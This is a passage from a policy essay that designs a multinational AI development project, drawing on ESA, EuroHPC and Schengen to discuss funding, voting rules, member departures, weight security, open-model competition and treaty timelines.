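*Safety research* needs common funding for a different reason. Most of its findings are more useful if everyone can read them, so a state that pays nothing benefits too. If the programme were optional, many states would wait for others to fund it. Members could contribute according to national income, as ESA's members do for its science programme. Researchers would still have to keep some results secret, such as ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

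Safety rules resemble limits on fishing, because a developer that skips a test saves time while others bear part of the risk. An exemption would attract work to the least careful member, so these rules must apply to every member.

That brings back the problem that a common rule may be no stricter than the least willing member will accept. The euro states eased a similar problem by making rescue loans conditional on ratifying the Fiscal Compact. An AI project could likewise reserve computing time and model access for states that accept its safety rules. This would put little pressure on a state with enough computing power of its own, and it would not restrain outsiders.

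### A worked design

Suppose ten states set up a project on this basis. All ten accept the same rules on protecting model weights, testing models and reporting accidents, and all admit inspectors. They also share the cost of inspections and safety research. Everything else is left to optional programmes, such as ones for frontier training, scientific models, and AI tools for public services.

Existing members admit new ones by qualified majority after inspectors check each applicant against published criteria. No single government could then keep out a qualified applicant for unrelated reasons, as happened to Romania with Schengen. Inspectors regularly return to all members, including the founders, so that states keep meeting the criteria after they join.

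Each member has one vote on the common rules. Tightening a rule takes seven of the ten votes and loosening one takes eight, which makes it harder for later entrants to weaken what the founders agreed.

Major decisions within an optional programme need approval from two-thirds of the participants that together provide two-thirds of the money, as in ESA. Training runs above an agreed size and any release of model weights also need approval from a majority of the non-participants. If six of ten member states fund frontier training, at least three of the other four would have to agree to such a run or release. This gives non-participants a strong veto, which the project should not extend to ordinary spending.

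A state that does not pay would lose its vote on the programme until it does, as already happens in EuroHPC. The project could also borrow ESA's geographic return, which awards contracts to each member's firms roughly in proportion to what that member contributes. This would not work for purchases such as AI chips, because a few companies dominate production and most members have no firm that could supply them.

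If a €10 billion programme spends €6 billion on chips, only €4 billion remains for buildings, power, software and other work. A state that pays 5%, or €500 million, could expect its firms to win about €200 million in contracts, and could also expect 5% of the members' computing time. The project should balance these returns over several years and let one team choose the engineers for a training run. ELDO's rocket failures showed the danger of letting each government control its own part of a single machine.

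### When a member leaves

EuroHPC lets a member leave six months after giving notice, but the member must still pay for commitments the organisation made before the notice. This works for supercomputers, since a departing state cannot take home a machine in another country. The same notice period would be dangerous for model weights, because six months is enough time to copy them. An AI project should end a departing member's access on the day it gives notice, while still requiring it to pay for earlier commitments.

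The departing state's engineers would still remember how the project trains its models. The project could limit what they know by telling staff only what their work requires, though that would also slow collaboration. Knowledge of training methods probably loses value as methods improve. Stolen weights may also lose commercial value, but they remain as capable of causing harm as when they were stolen.

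These precautions would offer little protection if the departing state hosted the main site, because its government could seize the building. A second site in another country would leave the remaining members with a copy of the weights, but would not stop the host from using its own copy. Sastry and colleagues discuss technical controls that might help, such as requiring several parties to authorise a training run or disabling chips remotely, but caution that some of these ideas still need fundamental research. The design can therefore survive the departure of an ordinary member, but it cannot safely survive the departure of its main host.

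### When one state supplies most of the computing

Suppose that all ten members join the frontier programme and one of them supplies 70% of its computing, which the project counts as a financial contribution. That state can block any major decision, because the other nine together contribute less than the required two-thirds. It also meets the financial requirement alone, so it needs only six other members to pass a decision.

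Capping the largest member's voting weight at 40% would not remove its veto, because the other nine would hold only 60%. With a cap of one-third, they could outvote it, but only if all nine agreed. But a state that can train models without its partners has little reason to accept such a cap.

This situation is realistic. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Clubic cites, considers pooling computing power an obvious step for middle-sized AI powers. He also thinks Europe and Canada still depend on the United States, where companies are building much larger sites. EuroHPC avoids domination by one state because the Commission holds half the votes, but a project outside the EU would have no comparable institution.

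A plausible compromise would let the dominant state keep its veto over how the project uses its machines but give it only one vote on safety rules. The other members could also maintain enough computing of their own to keep running the latest model if the dominant state withdrew, which would give them some protection. This design can make the dominant state's power more predictable, but that state still wouldn't be an equal member because it could leave if it disliked a safety rule.

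### When a partial member has weak security

A state that funds only scientific models might seem to pose little risk to the frontier programme. The danger arises if its laboratory receives the frontier weights to adapt them. Suppose each well-guarded site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, and that these chances are independent. With *n* such sites, the chance of at least one theft is

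1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

This comes to about 4% for two sites and 18% for ten. If one of the ten is much weaker and has a 20% chance instead, the total rises to 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why a member that contributes little money can still add a large security risk.

The project should therefore keep the weights at a few inspected sites and let the weaker member adapt and use models there over a secure connection. If someone steals that member's login details, the project can block the account, but it could not recall stolen weights. Inspectors should be able to suspend access immediately, and the suspension should stand unless a qualified majority of members overturns it. Under PESCO, by contrast, governments can suspend a state that fails to meet its requirements but have never done so.

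Poorer members might object that this gives them permanent second-class status. Publishing the standards and helping members with the cost of meeting them would address much of that objection. But the number of full copies should stay small even after every member has qualified, so most states would have to accept never holding one.

### Open models may make membership less attractive

The European arrangements kept their benefits, such as Schengen's passport-free borders, exclusive for years. But a state outside a joint AI project may soon be able to download a model as good as the project's. Edwards and Emberson found in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months.

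The project would have that four-month lead over open models only if it matched the best closed models. If it trailed them by three months, it would be only about one month ahead of the open ones. If it trailed them by more than four, states could get better models for free.

One reply is that four months is a long time when progress is fast. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Together, the two estimates suggest that a member might have a model that could complete eight-hour tasks while outsiders had one limited to four-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the estimates measure different things. The advantage would matter much more for cyber defence than for translating government forms.

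Even if a joint project releases its models openly, membership can offer benefits that outsiders cannot download. An open model still needs chips to run, and a state with few of them could value guaranteed computing time more than early access to a model. Outsiders can rent computing from commercial providers, but they may face higher prices or foreign export controls. Members would also vote on the safety rules and receive help with security.

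The gap could also widen if developers stopped publishing the weights of their most capable models, but a project should not count on that happening. It would be safer to make computing time the main reason to join and treat early access as an extra benefit.

### Treaties are slower than AI

Schengen's founders took almost ten years to open their borders after signing the agreement. They could wait because their main difficulty hardly changed in that time. The table shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would become during various negotiations if their length doubled every four months.

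| Process | Approximate months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| €90 billion Ukraine loan, from request to final approval | 4 | 2 times |
| Fiscal Compact, from signature to taking effect | 10 | 6 times |
| WAICO, from announcement to signature | 12 | 8 times |
| EuroHPC gigafactories, from EU plan to bidding deadline | 19 | 27 times |
| Schengen, from signature to open borders | 117 | Over 600 million times |

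The trend is too short to reasonably extend that far, so the last figure is not a forecast. But even a project that moved as fast as the Fiscal Compact would start work under rules its members had written for much weaker systems.

States do not need to settle everything before they begin. Canada joined EuroHPC under rules that already existed. Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally, as the EU and Canada have done with their trade agreement since 2017. A few states could start the AI project and admit others later. This would save time, but the founders would write the rules and latecomers would have to accept them, as happened in Schengen.

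The project could also keep technical limits out of its treaty. Governments would agree that large training runs need approval, and a technical body would revise the size limit every few months. Its revisions would take effect unless a majority of members rejected them. Some parliaments would be reluctant to delegate that much power, so the treaty would have to state clearly which limits the body could change.

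Neither solution makes it much quicker to train inspectors or secure a computing site. Schengen took ten years, and its members spent almost five of them preparing the systems required by the detailed convention they had already signed. States considering an AI project could build a joint inspectorate now and test it on existing computing sites before they agree on who will pay for the first model.
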